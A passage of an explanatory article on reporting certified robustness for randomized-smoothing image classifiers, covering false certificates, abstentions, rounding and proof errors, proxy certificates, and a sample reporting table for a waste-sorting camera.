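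Cohen and colleagues show how to correct certified accuracy for false certificates. If a classifier appears to certify 49% of 500 pictures, with a 0.1% chance of error on each, the corrected accuracy on those pictures is at least 48.0% with 99.9% confidence. Testing only 500 pictures adds more uncertainty than the false certificates do, with a margin of error of about four points when estimating accuracy on pictures in general.

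A service that certifies a million inputs a day could issue up to 1,000 false certificates a day at the usual 0.1% chance of error. Lowering that chance to one in a million only slightly reduces the largest radius that can be certified, from 3.81σ to 3.64σ with 100,000 noisy copies of each input.

The sample count in operation may be much smaller than the one used for certification, which leads to more abstentions. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier gave these results:

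| Copies per picture | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

With 100 copies, most of the extra abstentions replaced wrong answers. Excluding abstentions from the total would raise 65% to 74%, so a report should give the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. For systems that reject suspicious inputs, Carlini and colleagues also ask for a curve showing how the rejection threshold affects accuracy on unaltered inputs.

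#### Numerical precision and the proof itself

Computers round numbers, and a proof about exact numbers may not hold for rounded ones. If a deterministic verifier finds that the true label leads by less than the possible rounding error, it has not proved robustness. In smoothing, rounding in the final formula matters only at extreme radii. A radius of 6σ requires a p of about 1 − 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1, and the formula then gives an infinite radius.

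Rounding the budget can matter even at ordinary sizes. Papers often write 8/255 as 0.031, but 8/255 is about 0.0314. For images with whole-number colour values, a certificate at 0.031 covers changes of up to seven brightness steps but not eight.

A mistake in the proof or the code can cause a larger error than rounding. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) audited AuditVotes, a smoothing method that discards some noisy copies before the vote. The theorem uses each label's share of the remaining copies, but its proof uses shares of all copies. Suppose the filter keeps half the copies and 90% of those are classified as "cat". Putting 90% into the usual formula gives a radius of 1.28σ. But "cat" has only 45% of all copies and any other label has at most 5%, which supports a radius of only 0.76σ. The audit identifies the exact versions of the code, model and manuscript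 it checked, and other robustness claims should also identify the versions they cover.

#### Accepted false approvals

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes proxy certificates, which make certification much cheaper by accepting a stated risk of false approval. A false approval occurs when the system approves a prediction that an attack has changed. The basic method has four steps:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled pictures and note which ones it fails to certify.
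2. Add noise once to each of those pictures and record the classifier's confidence.
3. Set a threshold that these pictures rarely exceed.
4. In operation, add noise once to each new picture and approve the prediction if the confidence exceeds the threshold.

An attacker can raise the confidence, so the rate in step 3 must be lower than the accepted risk α:

rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

With an accepted risk of 5% and σ = 0.5, the permitted rate is 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. A few hundred pictures can't establish a rate as low as 0.08%, so the basic method can't approve anything at a radius of 0.75.

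At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, the proxy approved 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for the full certificate. It needed 51 network evaluations per image, 50 of them to choose the label, while the full certificate needed 2,000. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.29%.

The accepted 5% is a share of all inputs, including those the proxy rejects. If the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of its approvals could be false. At a radius of 0.5, where it approves 29%, up to 17% could be false. The risk is also an average, so it can be higher for some classes, and an attacker who chooses which pictures to submit can target those classes. The paper suggests using proxies for tasks that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate. The surrogate in *RRISE* also depends on a calibration set, so claims based on it should include the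 accepted risk and the source of the calibration pictures.

### A robustness claim filled in

The table shows what a checkable robustness claim could contain, using the hypothetical example of a camera that sorts waste into paper, plastic, metal and glass. The camera's lamps fade and flicker, so its smoothed classifier takes a vote over copies of each image with randomly shifted brightness. Brightness runs from 0 to 1.

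| Item to report | Entry for the waste-sorting camera |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Any uniform brightness shift of up to 0.10 |
| Reason for this budget | The largest of 299 shifts measured on site was 0.08, and the operator added a margin of 0.02 |
| Changes not covered | Tilt, dirt on the lens, deliberate tampering |
| System tested | One classifier with σ = 0.2, in the same version and with the same sample count as in operation |
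| Test set | 2,000 new pictures from the site, giving a margin of error of 1.4 points at the budget |
| Unaltered pictures | 94% right, 5% wrong, 1% abstained and passed to a person |
| Certificates at the budget | 88% certified and right, 3% certified and wrong |
| Accuracy under attack at the budget | 90%, after trying 41 brightness levels on each picture |
| Certified and right at other budgets | 91% at 0.05, 84% at 0.15, 78% at 0.20 |
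| Sample count and confidence | 1,000 copies, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate per picture |
| Numerical precision | 64-bit arithmetic, with certified radii rounded down |
| Accepted false approvals | None beyond the 0.1%, since the system uses no proxy |
| Next check of the budget | Monthly, by photographing a fixed grey card |
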